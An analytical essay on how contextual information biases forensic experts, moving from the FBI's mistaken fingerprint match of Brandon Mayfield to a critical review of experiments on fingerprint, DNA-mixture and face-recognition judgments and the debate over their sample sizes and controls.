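The two inquiries agreed more than it first appears. Gregoire Michaud of the Michigan State Police, a panel member, also described a confirmation bias that began with the unusual similarity of the prints. The inquiries disagreed mostly about what started the process. The Inspector General had much better evidence on that question, because the panel met before the FBI had formally identified Daoud and its members could not take the images away to study. The Inspector General could compare the print feature by feature with the correct finger.

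### Did Green's conclusion mislead the verifiers?

The panel called the examinations by Massey and Wieners "tainted" because both men knew what Green had concluded. Some members thought disagreement "was not an expected response" in the laboratory. One member worried that an ordinary examiner might not feel comfortable contradicting a supervisor such as Green.

The Inspector General found too little evidence to say that this had affected Massey. He refused to be interviewed and had left no notes of his reasoning, because the laboratory required a verifier to write only the word "verified", a signature and a date. What the inquiry could learn was mostly in his favour. He had waited for the original inked cards, he did not depend on Green for assignments or promotion, and several colleagues said that he would not let another examiner's opinion influence him. (Mayfield's lawyers alleged that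 the FBI chose Massey because past reprimands would make him eager to agree. His three false matches dated from between 1969 and 1974, when he was a clerk making about 60 comparisons an hour between inked cards, and the Inspector General did not think they made him unfit to verify.)

Wieners, however, admitted that he thought so highly of the two men that knowing their conclusions had biased his own review. The Inspector General reasonably gave this little weight as evidence about the verification procedure, since Wieners was not the official verifier and had not carried out a full examination. His admission is still direct testimony that colleagues' conclusions swayed an experienced examiner in this case, and he had no obvious reason to invent it.

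The Inspector General also relied on the fact that Moses, the court-appointed expert, had reached the same conclusion. Moses did not work for the FBI, so any reluctance among FBI examiners to contradict a colleague should not have affected him. He made the same mistake anyway, so such reluctance may not have caused Massey's mistake either.

This argument assumes that a first conclusion can influence a second examiner only through reluctance to contradict a colleague. An examiner with nothing to fear from disagreeing may still see an unclear print differently after hearing that a respected laboratory has matched it. Moses was in that position. The court had appointed him to review the FBI's identification, so he necessarily knew about it, and by his own account he moved towards agreement with the Bureau as he counted the minutiae. He had a different employer from Massey, but both knew the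 result. We would expect his mistake if the prints were similar enough to mislead anyone, but also if the FBI's conclusion had influenced him. Telling these explanations apart would have required an examiner who had not heard of the match, but nobody gave the prints to one.

Mayfield's lawyers had picked Moses, so any loyalty he felt to them should have made him look for reasons to reject the match. He still accepted it in his testimony, which suggests that the resemblance between the prints was very persuasive, though we can't tell how persuasive it would have been if the FBI hadn't already endorsed the match.

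Other people knew the FBI's conclusion and were not convinced. Green showed the prints to a colleague, partly because he was proud of the identification, but the colleague was troubled by the upper left of print 17 and did not think it was a separate touch. The Spanish examiners disagreed outright, though they may have had an expectation of their own. On 22 March, before receiving Mayfield's prints, the Spanish police told the FBI's representative in Madrid that they wanted to be sure of the match. He put this down to their amazement that an American's print had turned up when the other suspects were local Moroccans. If the Spanish examiners shared that surprise, facts about the case may have helped them to see what was wrong with the match.

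### What the laboratory knew when it refused to reconsider

By 13 April, when the Spanish laboratory reported its negative result, Green and Wieners knew that Mayfield was a Muslim, had represented a convicted terrorist, and was associated with other people the FBI was investigating for terrorism. Prejudice could have affected their work at this point, and Wieners said something like that probably happened. He told the Inspector General that if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from washing-machine advertisements, the laboratory might have revisited the match with more scepticism and caught the mistake.

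Wieners looked at the prints again in April. The upper left of print 17 still bothered him, so he searched all ten of Mayfield's fingers for an area that might have made it. He found none, but he and Green kept to their explanation that it came from a second touch by Mayfield. Finding such an area could have supported that explanation, but failing to find one did not count against the match, because they could always attribute the mark to a part of a fingertip that had not been recorded.

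The Inspector General thought the laboratory should have learned the full basis of the Spanish objection before committing itself again, and should have given the prints to an examiner who had not yet taken a position. Other parts of the FBI and the federal prosecutors, not the laboratory, pressed for the meeting in Madrid. Wieners said he went there to explain the FBI's position and had not expected the Spanish to present theirs.

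The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General concluded that the primary causes of this failure were the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's overconfidence in its examiners. It also found that Mayfield's religion, though not the sole or primary cause, "likely contributed", as did his work for Battle and other facts from the investigation.

That seems about right, although the evidence for it is thin. Wieners was guessing how he would have treated a different suspect, which people are not very good at, and he already knew that the match was wrong. But his admission embarrassed both himself and the FBI, which makes it easier to believe. His remark covers all of Mayfield's circumstances, so we can't separate the effect of religion from that of the connection to Battle. The best evidence that overconfidence mattered more is that Green still believed in May that the print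 was Mayfield's, even after the Spanish had named Daoud.

The agents and the laboratory were also relying on each other. The agents had looked into Mayfield's life only because the laboratory had matched his print, and what they found then made the laboratory less willing to doubt the match. Meanwhile, the agents trusted the match even when their own evidence pointed the other way. One agent wrote that if Mayfield was guilty, he was "one cool customer". The agents had found no record of foreign travel, so the affidavit for his arrest stated that he might have travelled under a false name. When the Inspector General asked what had made false travel documents likely, the fingerprint was the only evidence witnesses could offer that predated the first draft of that claim.

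### What a single error can't settle

Of the four kinds of outside information that might have misled the examiners, only the exemplar left traces that investigators could check against the correct finger. The case shows its influence about as well as any real case could. Wieners's statements about himself are the main evidence on a colleague's conclusion and facts about the suspect, and they suggest but don't prove that these mattered. There is little evidence that the computer's ranking mattered.

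Even the evidence about the exemplar comes from one examiner and one print. We therefore can't infer from the Mayfield case how often outside information changes a conclusion, or whether Green and Massey would have avoided the mistake without it. The resemblance alone might have misled them. To find out, researchers would have to give the same prints to several examiners and vary only what each of them knows.

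## Do case facts and reference samples change what experts conclude?

Such experiments are hard to arrange because few working examiners are available, and those who know they are being tested may take more care than usual. Nevertheless, the psychologist Itiel Dror and David Charlton, who supervised a British police fingerprint laboratory, ran several in the years after the Mayfield error. Charlton's *An Industrial Revolution for Fingerprint Science* (2011) describes them in full.

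### Violent crimes and unclear prints

In 2005 Dror, Charlton and two colleagues reported an experiment in which 27 university students judged 96 pairs of fingerprints as the same or different. The students could not answer that they were unsure. Half the pairs were clear, and the rest were too poor in quality to have a definite right answer.

The students judged the first 24 pairs with no information about a crime. For the second 24, they read about minor offences such as bicycle theft and saw photographs of the stolen goods. For the third 24, they read about crimes such as murder and saw photographs of victims. The last 24 also came with violent stories and photographs, and the words "guilty" and "same" flashed on the screen for 88 milliseconds just before the prints appeared.

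The stories made no real difference to the clear pairs. Half of these matched, and students called between 46 and 54 per cent of them the same at every stage. On the unclear pairs, they said "same" 47 per cent of the time with no story, 49 per cent after minor crimes, 58 per cent after violent crimes, and 66 per cent when the flashed words were added to the violent crimes. Each stage had 12 unclear pairs, so the rise from 47 to 66 per cent is about two extra "same" answers per student.

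The researchers put every student through the stages in the same order to keep strong emotions from carrying over into the calmer stages. A similar pattern could therefore have appeared if students became readier to say "same" just because the session went on. The steady results on the clear pairs count somewhat against this explanation, although students were unlikely to change their answers when the right one was obvious. Since the unclear pairs had no right answer, the experiment can show that students became readier to see a match, but not that they became less accurate.

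### Five experts and the Madrid story

Charlton expected trained examiners to be immune to contextual bias. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*, he was certain they would stand by matches they had made years before, and in 2004 he urged Dror not to waste time testing this, but Dror insisted.

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience. The experts had agreed in writing to be tested without their knowledge at any point in the next 12 months. For each expert, the researchers took from the archives a pair of prints that the same expert had declared a match in a real case in 2000. Two other experienced examiners, who knew nothing about the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched.

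A colleague then gave each expert the old pair and said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. The researchers had chosen only experts who did not know what Mayfield's print looked like. The experts could take as long as they wanted and were told to ignore the story and judge only the prints. One expert again declared a match. Three now said the prints definitely did not match, and one said there was not enough information to decide.

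No expert in this experiment re-examined an old pair without the story, so we can't tell directly how many would have changed their minds anyway. But noise alone is an unlikely explanation. Even if examiners reversed a third of their old identifications at random, at least four out of five would reverse theirs only about one time in 22.

A more serious limitation is the strength of the story. The FBI had publicly admitted that its Madrid match was wrong, so if an expert believed the colleague's story, they already knew the answer. Asking someone to ignore that is rather different from asking them to ignore a suspect's criminal record. Dror and colleagues acknowledged that they had used an extreme story and called for experiments with subtler ones. They also argued that their result would matter even if they had tested ten times as many experts and none of the others had changed, since nearly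 one in ten would still have been susceptible. This is a reasonable argument that such influence exists, but it doesn't establish how large the influence is in ordinary casework.

The story also pushed the experts away from a match, whereas the FBI's examiners had wrongly declared one. It may be easier to persuade an examiner to reject a match than to declare one, because a single unexplained difference is enough to rule a match out.

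### Confessions and alibis

Dror and Charlton's next experiment, *Why Experts Make Errors* (2006), used more ordinary case facts and tested for bias toward both identification and exclusion. Six experts each judged eight pairs of prints from their own past cases, for 48 trials in total. Each expert had originally declared four of the pairs identifications and four exclusions, and two other examiners had confirmed these decisions. Half the pairs were difficult. The head of each laboratory told the experts that their answers would help with a project on problematic prints, so they knew about an assessment but not its real purpose.

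Half the pairs came with no case information, and the rest came with information that suggested the wrong answer. If the expert had originally declared an identification, the instructions might say that the suspect was in police custody at the time of the crime. If the expert had declared an exclusion, the instructions might say that the suspect had confessed. Charlton lists every decision, so we can separate the cases where the information suggested an exclusion from those where it suggested an identification.

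| Original decision | Changed with no story | Changed with a misleading story |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 1 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Exclusion | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

In the trials with stories, experts changed four conclusions, all after stories suggesting that the suspect was innocent and none after stories suggesting guilt. Three of the conclusions became exclusions, and in the fourth case the expert could not decide. The one expert who changed an exclusion to an identification, the kind of mistake that put Mayfield in jail, had received no story about that pair.

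Twelve trials are too few to show that confessions are harmless. If a confession led examiners to a false match one time in ten, twelve trials would still produce no false matches about 28 per cent of the time. But the experiment provides no evidence that confessions lead to false matches. Its overall result is also weak, because if the six changes had fallen at random across the 48 trials, four or more would have occurred in trials with misleading stories about one time in three.

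*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) reports that examiners in the experiment changed 17 per cent of their judgments after hearing of a confession or an alibi. That figure is correct for the trials that included such information (4 of 24), but the same examiners also changed 8 per cent of their judgments (2 of 24) in trials without it. One expert made three of the six changes, and five of the six involved difficult pairs. The students had also wavered only on unclear prints, so case facts probably matter most when the prints are ambiguous.

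In 2008 Dror and the psychologist Robert Rosenthal published a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones, on how reliable forensic experts are and how easily they are biased. The two experiments with fingerprint experts had tested at most eleven experts between them, so any estimate based on them is bound to be rough.

### The same DNA without the case story

Courts tend to treat DNA as more objective than fingerprints, with good reason when the sample is clean and comes from one person. A mixture is harder to interpret because it contains DNA from several people, and the analyst has to judge from a chart of peaks whether a suspect's DNA could be among it. *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation* (Dror and Hampikian, 2011) used a mixture from a gang rape case in Georgia. One of the attackers had testified against other men in return for a lighter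 sentence, and the men he named denied taking part. Under state law, the court would probably not have admitted his testimony without supporting evidence. The DNA analysts in the case provided that support by reporting that they could not exclude one of the named men.

Dror and Hampikian gave the same charts to 17 analysts at one accredited government laboratory, along with the DNA profiles of the victim and three suspects and the technical details they needed. They left out the story of the case. Twelve analysts excluded the man, four found the evidence inconclusive, and one agreed with the original analysts that he could not be excluded.

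The disagreement among the 17 is the more secure finding. They had the same information and followed the same guidelines, so the case story can't explain why they gave three different answers. Such disagreement is noise, and other work suggests there is a lot of it. Dror and Hampikian cite research by John Butler of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, who sent identical mixture data to many laboratories. Their statistics for the same profiles ranged from 1 in 434,600 to about 1 in a quadrillion.

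It is much less clear that the plea bargain influenced the original analysts. There were only two, according to BlueSci (2012), and nobody assigned them at random to hear about it. They may have differed from the 17 in training, the rules they followed or how cautious they were. One of the 17 reached the same conclusion as the original analysts without hearing about the plea bargain, so the original analysts could have reached it without being biased. The choice of case could also matter, because researchers are more likely to notice a case if its DNA result looks odd, and analysts new to the case would tend to disagree with an odd result whatever had caused it.

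A fair test would give the mixture to a large group of analysts and tell a random half of them about the plea bargain. Dror and Hampikian were rightly cautious, writing that this information may have biased the original analysts and that it is hard to draw scientific conclusions from real casework. Later summaries are often less careful. Stewart and Kukucka, for example, say the study showed that analysts formed different opinions if they knew about the plea bargain, which this comparison cannot establish.

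### How examiners revise a latent print after seeing the exemplar

The best evidence of bias in the Mayfield case is that Green reinterpreted five of his seven original minutiae after he saw the exemplar. In *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners’ markup between Analysis and Comparison* (2014), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues looked for such changes in 170 examiners. The researchers came from the FBI Laboratory and Noblis, a research organisation that works with it.

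Each examiner received 22 pairs of prints. In 17 pairs both prints came from the same finger, and in five they came from different fingers, but the examiners did not know these numbers. The software first showed only the latent print. The examiner marked its minutiae, coloured it to show how clear each area was, and judged whether it was good enough to identify someone. The exemplar then appeared, and the examiner could revise the marks while the software recorded any changes. After setting aside prints of no value, the researchers had 2,957 comparisons to analyse.

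Every examiner revised some marks, and examiners added or deleted minutiae in 90.3 per cent of identifications. Across all comparisons, they left 87 per cent of their original minutiae in place, moved 6 per cent and deleted 7 per cent. They also added new minutiae equal to 17 per cent of the original number.

If examiners made changes like these only because they were looking at a print for a second time, it should not matter whose finger the exemplar came from. The table shows the number of minutiae examiners added as a percentage of those they had marked at first.

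| Examiner's conclusion | Exemplar from the same finger | Exemplar from a different finger |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 21.1 | One case only |
| Inconclusive | 14.4 | 5.1 |
| Exclusion | 8.5 | 4.6 |

Examiners added far more minutiae to a latent print when the exemplar came from the same finger, even if they then failed to match the two prints. The pattern held when Ulery and colleagues considered only latent prints that had been paired both with an exemplar from the same finger and with one from a different finger. The exemplar therefore affects what examiners mark on the latent print.

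Changing which minutiae are marked after seeing an exemplar can be harmless or even helpful. An exemplar from the right finger shows where the real minutiae are, and an examiner who looks there again may find one that was easy to miss. A panel of examiners reviewed a small sample of the changes and thought most were reasonable, but occasionally found marks that nobody could have detected without the exemplar. Examiners also added many more minutiae in unclear areas than in clear ones (30 per cent against 13 per cent), and unclear areas are where an exemplar from the wrong finger could most easily mislead them.

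Some identifications depended heavily on the added minutiae. Examiners made 140 identifications that relied on eight or fewer corresponding minutiae. In 93 of them, at least one of these minutiae was missing from the examiner's first reading, and in 85 the examiner had originally marked fewer than six.

In the study, 1,695 of 1,696 identifications were correct. This is only limited reassurance because most of the pairs did match, so an examiner who read features into the latent print would usually have reached the right answer anyway. Only 578 of the comparisons involved different fingers, and one of those ended in a false identification.

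That comparison at first resembles the Mayfield error. The examiner marked 17 minutiae before seeing the exemplar, then deleted 16, moved the other and added 13. The match therefore depended almost entirely on features not in the first reading. The examiner rated the comparison easy. Of the ten other examiners who judged the same pair, eight excluded it and two were inconclusive.

But this examiner kept none of the original minutiae in 16 of 22 comparisons, and deleted 7.5 per comparison, while the typical examiner deleted fewer than one. The examiner apparently started again out of habit, so we can't attribute the error to this particular exemplar. Ulery and colleagues blamed incautious work. They also found that examiners sometimes made extensive changes before reaching a correct identification, so such changes alone don't show that a match is wrong.

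By these standards, it was normal for Green to add minutiae after he saw Mayfield's print. He went from seven to 15, a much larger increase than average, but he had marked the seven for a database search and not as a full record of the print. His five reinterpretations are harder to compare because Ulery and colleagues counted a minutia as retained if it stayed in the same place. Four of the five turned a fork into an ending or the reverse, and they would have counted all four as retained. Their figures may therefore understate how often examiners reinterpret what they have marked.

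Examiners also agreed more in their marks after seeing the exemplar. Among identifications, the share of minutiae in clear areas that every examiner marked rose from 17 to 23 per cent. They may have found more of the real features, but seeing the same exemplar could also have led them to agree on mistakes.

### Does an exemplar make examiners see more?

Dror, Charlton and colleagues found what seems to be the opposite. They gave 20 experienced examiners ten latent prints, five alone and five beside the matching exemplar, and asked them to count the minutiae. The examiners counted an average of 12.7 in the prints shown alone and 10.1 in those shown with an exemplar. (Ulery and colleagues report this as an increase, but the table in Charlton's thesis shows a decrease.) The effect varied widely between prints, with the average falling from 20.1 to 10.8 in one and barely changing in another.

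Charlton suggests that examiners with an exemplar in front of them stop looking once they have found enough to compare. In the FBI and Noblis study, examiners had already marked the latent print when they saw the exemplar, so they could only add to or revise their work. If Charlton is right, the two results are compatible. His result also gives some reason for concern, because an examiner who stops after finding enough similarities may miss a part of the print that does not match. Schiffer and Champod found that the exemplar had no effect on the number of minutiae, but they tested students.

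Minutiae counts also vary widely when the same examiner repeats them. Charlton describes ten other examiners who counted the minutiae in ten prints twice, a few months apart, with no exemplar either time. They gave the same number only 16 per cent of the time. One examiner counted 8 minutiae in a print and later found 17 in it. Any before-and-after comparison, including the one between Green's two readings, has to allow for this variation. The best evidence that Green was biased is therefore the direction of his changes, all of which brought the Madrid print closer to Mayfield's.

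An exemplar may also affect whether an examiner thinks a latent print is worth comparing. Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim, in *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability for Identification*, found that examiners were more likely to call a latent print suitable when they saw it beside an exemplar that did not match. In the FBI and Noblis study, examiners who revised their opinion of a print after seeing a non-matching exemplar more often lowered it than raised it. The results may differ because the examiners in the FBI and Noblis study had already recorded a judgment of the print before they saw the exemplar.

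Seeing an exemplar from the same finger raised examiners' opinion of some latent prints. When they had judged a latent print good enough only to exclude people, and the exemplar then came from the same finger, they declared an identification 26 per cent of the time. The figure was 1.8 per cent in an earlier study by the same group, where examiners did not have to mark any features. Ulery and colleagues suspect that examiners came to think better of the print partly because they had marked each point of agreement. These identifications were correct, but a close non-match also has many points of agreement to mark.

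A required number of matching points can add to the temptation to work backwards from the exemplar. British examiners once needed 16 points to declare an identification. In a 1996 study, Evett and Williams found that some examiners reached an "inner conviction" that the prints matched and then used the exemplar to "tease the points out" of the latent print. These examiners decided first and collected the evidence afterwards, the reverse of what ACE-V prescribes. Examiners also tended to avoid reporting exactly 15 points.

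### Rankings and similarity scores

The order in which a database search lists candidates might also influence an examiner's comparison. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, gave 23 examiners a total of 3,680 candidate lists as part of their normal casework. Each list had 15 candidates, and the researchers varied the position of the matching print. According to Stewart and Kukucka, examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

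This is stronger evidence than the early experiments on case facts, because it comes from thousands of lists and the researchers controlled the order. An examiner has good reason to look at the top candidate first, but a high rank should not make the examiner accept a weaker resemblance. In an earlier report on the research, *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability of Subsequent Examiner Conclusions*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) noted that examiners had no guidelines on how to adjust their threshold for a match when a candidate came from a database.

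The finding does little to explain the Mayfield error, since Mayfield was only fourth on the list.

Stewart and Kukucka tested similar influences on face recognition, in which software searches a database for faces similar to a picture of an unknown offender. Their participants were 149 American adults recruited online, not professional examiners. In each of two searches, participants compared an offender's face with three candidates, rated each one's similarity from 1 to 7, and then picked one as the offender or answered "none of them". All the candidates were presumably innocent people who looked somewhat like the offender.

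In one search, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates similarity scores of 98, 90 and 84. On average, participants rated the candidate with the highest score as most similar (4.2) and the one with the lowest as least similar (3.2). But the scores did not affect whom they picked. Among participants who picked someone, each candidate received about a third of the choices.

In the other search, each candidate came with a randomly assigned fact. One had convictions for similar crimes, one was already in prison when the crime took place, and one had served in the military. This time the facts did affect the choice. Of the 84 participants who picked someone, 51 per cent chose the man with similar convictions, 26 per cent the man in prison and 23 per cent the man with military service. The man in prison could not have committed the crime, so he should have been chosen far less often than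 the other two. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some participants noticed the prison record and missed the dates.

In the search with scores, 74 per cent of participants picked an innocent person, and 57 per cent did so in the search with case facts. These figures don't measure bias, because every participant saw scores in one search and case facts in the other, so we don't know how many would have picked someone with neither. The evidence of bias is that participants' choices were split unevenly between the candidates only in the search with case facts.

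It is too early to conclude that case facts sway people's choices and scores do not. The search with scores used white faces and the one with case facts used black faces. Most participants were white, and people generally find faces of another race harder to tell apart. Many participants were also not paying close attention, which probably weakened any effect of the information. Only 14 per cent made fewer than two errors on a six-item check of what they had seen.

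Professional examiners tend to be more cautious than novices about declaring that two faces match, so they might have picked fewer innocent people. But many of the people who run these searches for the police are not professional examiners. Stewart and Kukucka cite a government report that found only 5 per cent of the FBI agents who had used face recognition had completed formal training in it.

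## How strong is the experimental evidence?

Most of the experiments on fingerprints, DNA and faces have an obvious weakness. Some tested only a few experts, some tested members of the public, and some had no control group to judge the same evidence without the biasing information. Together, weak studies can still provide good evidence if their weaknesses differ and their results consistently support the same conclusion. In 2019 Glinda Cooper and Vanessa Meterko of the Innocence Project, an American organisation that works to free wrongly convicted people, published a systematic review of these experiments.

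### What the 2019 review found

Cooper and Meterko found 29 studies of cognitive bias in 14 forensic disciplines. Eleven concerned fingerprints, and no other discipline had more than three. Innocence Project researchers described some of the studies in a summary for CSAFE, a research centre for forensic statistics. One study tested whether the clothes found with a skeleton affected anthropologists' opinion of its sex. Others tested whether examiners' conclusions changed when they compared a hair from a crime scene with a line-up of hairs from several people instead of with one suspect's hair.

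Nine of eleven studies found that facts about a suspect or a crime influenced the conclusions of working examiners or trainees. All four studies of how examiners used exemplars also found an influence, as did all four in which examiners knew about an earlier decision.

That makes 17 out of 19, which is almost too consistent for studies this small, because small experiments often miss real effects. If each of the 19 had an even chance of detecting a real effect, 17 or more would succeed only about one time in 2,700. (This figure is rough because the same study may count in more than one group.) So either the effects were large, or the review counted some results that could easily be chance, or researchers who found nothing tended not to publish. We can't tell how much each explanation contributed. The tally is good evidence that outside information can sway experts, but it doesn't reliably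 show how often that happens.

### Small samples and missing controls

The critics relied heavily on the same review. Curley, Munro and Lages (2020), in *An inconvenient truth*, pointed out that 13 of the 21 studies of practitioners had fewer than 25 participants. The average was about 37, or about 29 without one experiment that had 192. None of the 29 studies in the review explained how the researchers had randomised their trials. Some left out basic statistics such as the size of the effect, and some used unsuitable statistical tests.

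In a longer review, *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions*, Curley, Munro and colleagues added that the experiment with the Madrid story had tested only five experts and had no control group of people judging the same evidence without the biasing information. They also doubted that students in a psychology laboratory behave like examiners at work.

They also objected that few studies had measured accuracy. Information about a case can change an examiner's answers without making them less accurate on average. In an experiment by Searston, Tangen and Eva, participants were more likely to declare a match when the crime was severe, but their overall accuracy stayed about the same. This can happen because someone who says "match" more often will make more correct matches as well as more false ones. Unchanged overall accuracy can therefore hide an increase in false matches, the kind of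 error made in Mayfield's case.

In a reply titled *People who live in ivory towers shouldn't throw stones*, the psychologist Jeff Kukucka (2020) objected to the critics' statement that researchers had "consistently failed" to keep participants unaware of a study's purpose. Cooper and Meterko had found a critical failure of this kind in only one study. Many of the studies had also tested the same people with and without the biasing information, so there were no separate groups that might have differed from the start. On accuracy, Kukucka argued that even a correct conclusion misleads a court if the examiner reached it with the help of a confession, because the court will take it for independent evidence.

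In their *Author response* (2020), Curley, Munro and Lages admitted that they had misdescribed the participants in one of Kukucka's studies. They stood by the rest, and quoted Cooper and Meterko's remark that other studies had also fallen short of the ideal on blinding. Those studies did fall short, but that is much less serious than a critical failure, so Kukucka seems to have been right on this point.

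The critics had a stronger case about sample sizes. Kukucka had calculated that studies of practitioners were growing by about seven participants a year. When Curley and colleagues left out the experiment with 192 participants, the growth fell to about three a year, which could easily be due to chance. Samples may well be getting larger, but the 19 studies in the calculation can't establish that.

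Dror and Charlton had defended small samples years earlier. The most realistic test hides the experiment in ordinary work, which requires a cooperative laboratory manager, access to experts' old cases, and experts who have agreed to covert testing. Few people meet these conditions, so samples are small. Dror and Charlton also argued that comparing experts with their own past decisions makes each result more informative, because differences between people can't explain it.

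This is a good reason to run such experiments and fairly explains why they are small, but estimates from small samples are still imprecise. Comparing experts with their own past decisions is also a problem, because experts sometimes change their minds for no apparent reason.

### How much do examiners change their minds anyway?

Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, measured how often examiners change their decisions when no contextual information prompts them to. Seventy-two examiners each judged 25 pairs of prints that they had already judged about seven months earlier. They repeated 89.1 per cent of their identifications and 90.1 per cent of their exclusions, so about one in ten of these decisions changed. Most of the changed decisions became inconclusive.

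If examiners change one decision in ten when given their old cases with a misleading story, that isn't evidence of bias unless they would change fewer without the story. The best way to check is to give the same examiners other old cases without a story.

In Dror and Charlton's 2006 experiment, six experts re-examined prints they had already judged, some with a misleading story, such as a confession or an alibi, and some without one. They changed two of 24 decisions without a story, which is close to the rate that Ulery and colleagues later found, and four of 24 with one. That difference is too small to rule out chance. To meet the usual standard, under which chance should produce such a result less than one time in 20, they would have had to change eight of the 24 decisions they made with a story.

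The experiment was also too small to show that such stories are harmless. Suppose examiners change 10 per cent of their decisions when given no story. The table shows how often an experiment with 24 decisions in each condition would detect, by that standard, a higher rate with a story.

| True rate of change with a story | Chance of detecting the increase |
|---|---|
| 20 per cent | About 15 per cent |
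| 30 per cent | About 43 per cent |
| 45 per cent | About 82 per cent |

If contextual information doubled the rate at which experts changed their decisions, it would matter a great deal in criminal casework, but an experiment of this size would usually miss the effect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling, researchers would need about 175 decisions in each condition, roughly seven times as many as this experiment had. Even these figures overstate the experiment's ability to detect an effect, because they treat all 48 decisions as independent, and one expert made three of the six changes.

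The experiment with the Madrid story is better evidence, although it tested only five experts. If examiners spontaneously change about 11 per cent of their identifications, at least four out of five would do so in only about one in 1,500 such experiments. The pairs in that experiment were difficult, so the true rate of spontaneous changes was probably higher, but it would have to be very high to explain the result. Three of the four experts who changed their decisions also switched to a definite exclusion, whereas spontaneous changes mostly end in an inconclusive result. Five people can be enough to detect a very large effect, but this one came from practically telling the experts the answer. The ordinary case facts in the later experiment had a smaller effect or none.

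### Studies that found little or no effect

Hall and Player (2008) tested far more fingerprint experts than Dror and Charlton did, and found less evidence of bias. They recruited 70 experts from London's Metropolitan Police, with an average of 11 years' experience, though 12 were managers who no longer examined prints. The researchers superimposed a print from a known right forefinger on the corner of a £50 note, which made the print hard to read, and randomly assigned each expert one of two crime reports. According to a summary of the experiment, one report described a forgery and the other described a crime meant to provoke more emotion. The more emotional report did not detectably change the experts' conclusions.

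The result is useful, but it comes from a single print, and the experts might have responded differently to another. The experiment also tested only one kind of influence. A report of a terrible crime may upset an examiner or make them keen to solve the case, but unlike a confession, it gives them no reason to expect this particular suspect's print to match.

Curley and colleagues also point to two studies by Kerstholt and others in which irrelevant facts about the case did not influence examiners. In one, the examiners assessed shoeprints, and in the other they judged whether a particular gun had fired a bullet. Kerstholt's group then looked at real firearms cases in which a second examiner had repeated the first one's work. The second examiner was readier to conclude that the gun had fired the bullet. The group had expected the opposite, because the first examiner usually knew more about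 the case. This result counts somewhat against the idea that case facts push examiners towards a match, though the two examinations may have differed in other ways.

Another study on the critics' list is harder to interpret. Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim found that outside information influenced novices more than experts, and that novices made 46 errors while experts made four. Curley and colleagues take this as a sign that experts can resist bias. But Cooper and Meterko found a critical failure of blinding in this study. If the experts guessed what the researchers were testing, they may have resisted the information more than they would at work.

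*The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material on forensic evidence analysis* (Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues, 2024) also compared experts with novices. Fingerprint examiners and students received a mock case with the full case summary, a version without the irrelevant facts, or no summary. They then compared fingerprints and footwear impressions, some of which matched. Neither removing the irrelevant facts nor withholding the whole summary had a detectable effect on their judgments.

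Null results need the same scrutiny as positive ones, because a study with few participants or mostly easy comparisons can easily miss a real influence. Still, these studies make it unlikely that case facts routinely have effects as large as the Madrid story's.

Pena and colleagues also found that the fingerprint examiners were better than students at comparing fingerprints, but no better at comparing footwear impressions. This supports the complaint that students are poor substitutes for fingerprint examiners, at least on fingerprints. It doesn't show which group is easier to bias, and that question is still open. Dror argues that experts are just as susceptible as novices, and the flawed study by Langenburg and colleagues is weak evidence against him.

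### The critics' own experiment

Curley and Munro have since run an experiment that meets several of their own demands. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025) tested 195 people recruited online. Each participant watched 36 short videos of a person walking down a corridor, made to look like security camera footage. After each video they read a statement, then saw a photograph and decided whether it showed the same person, which it did in half the trials.

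The researchers told participants that a "super-recogniser", someone with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, thought the photograph matched the video, thought it did not match, or had seen neither. They rotated the videos so that each appeared with every kind of statement. The table shows the average scores converted into error rates.

| Super-recogniser's supposed opinion | False matches when the people differed | Missed matches when the person was the same |
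|---|---|---|
| Match | 24.5% | 16.5% |
| None | 21.3% | 17.7% |
| Not a match | 16.6% | 24.5% |

The supposed opinion swayed participants, who made fewer errors when it was correct than when it was wrong. Since it was correct half the time, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Participants were right about 80 per cent of the time whichever statement they read, so overall accuracy alone would not have revealed the bias.

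Wrongly telling people that the faces did not match raised missed matches from 17.7 to 24.5 per cent, a rise too large to attribute to chance. Wrongly telling them that the faces did match raised false matches from 21.3 to 24.5 per cent, which could be due to chance. The 2006 experiment showed a similar pattern. The evidence that outside information can lead people to reject a match is therefore stronger than the evidence that it can lead them to declare one, although Mayfield's arrest resulted from a false match.

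This result may not apply to fingerprint examiners, because the participants were untrained and had to remember a face instead of comparing two images side by side. But the experiment had a control condition, a reasonable number of participants and known correct answers, and it still showed bias. This makes it harder to argue that the earlier findings came only from poor methods. However, Curley and colleagues describe research on contextual bias in forensic judgments as still in its infancy.

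Context has also influenced trained people in an experiment with a proper control group. *The Forensic Confirmation Bias* compared 58 crime scene investigators with 36 students. Before examining a deliberately ambiguous mock crime scene, participants received information suggesting suicide, information suggesting a violent death, or no information. The information affected their first impression of the scene and the number of traces they wanted to secure. An investigator who secures fewer traces may leave evidence behind, so context could do damage before any laboratory examiner is involved. Because the scene was ambiguous, though, we can't call either impression wrong.

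### When is the influence largest?

Dror and Charlton's experiments with students and with experts both suggested that outside information matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. We would expect this, since an examiner who can plainly see that two prints differ has little need for other clues.

The 2025 face experiment provides weaker support. Half the participants watched sharp videos and half watched blurred ones. Compared with a correct opinion from the super-recogniser, a wrong one lowered accuracy by about 6 percentage points with sharp videos and by 9 or 10 points with blurred ones. The effect was larger with blurred videos, as expected, but the difference could be due to chance. Participants were wrong nearly one time in five even with sharp videos, so those videos were hardly equivalent to a clear fingerprint.

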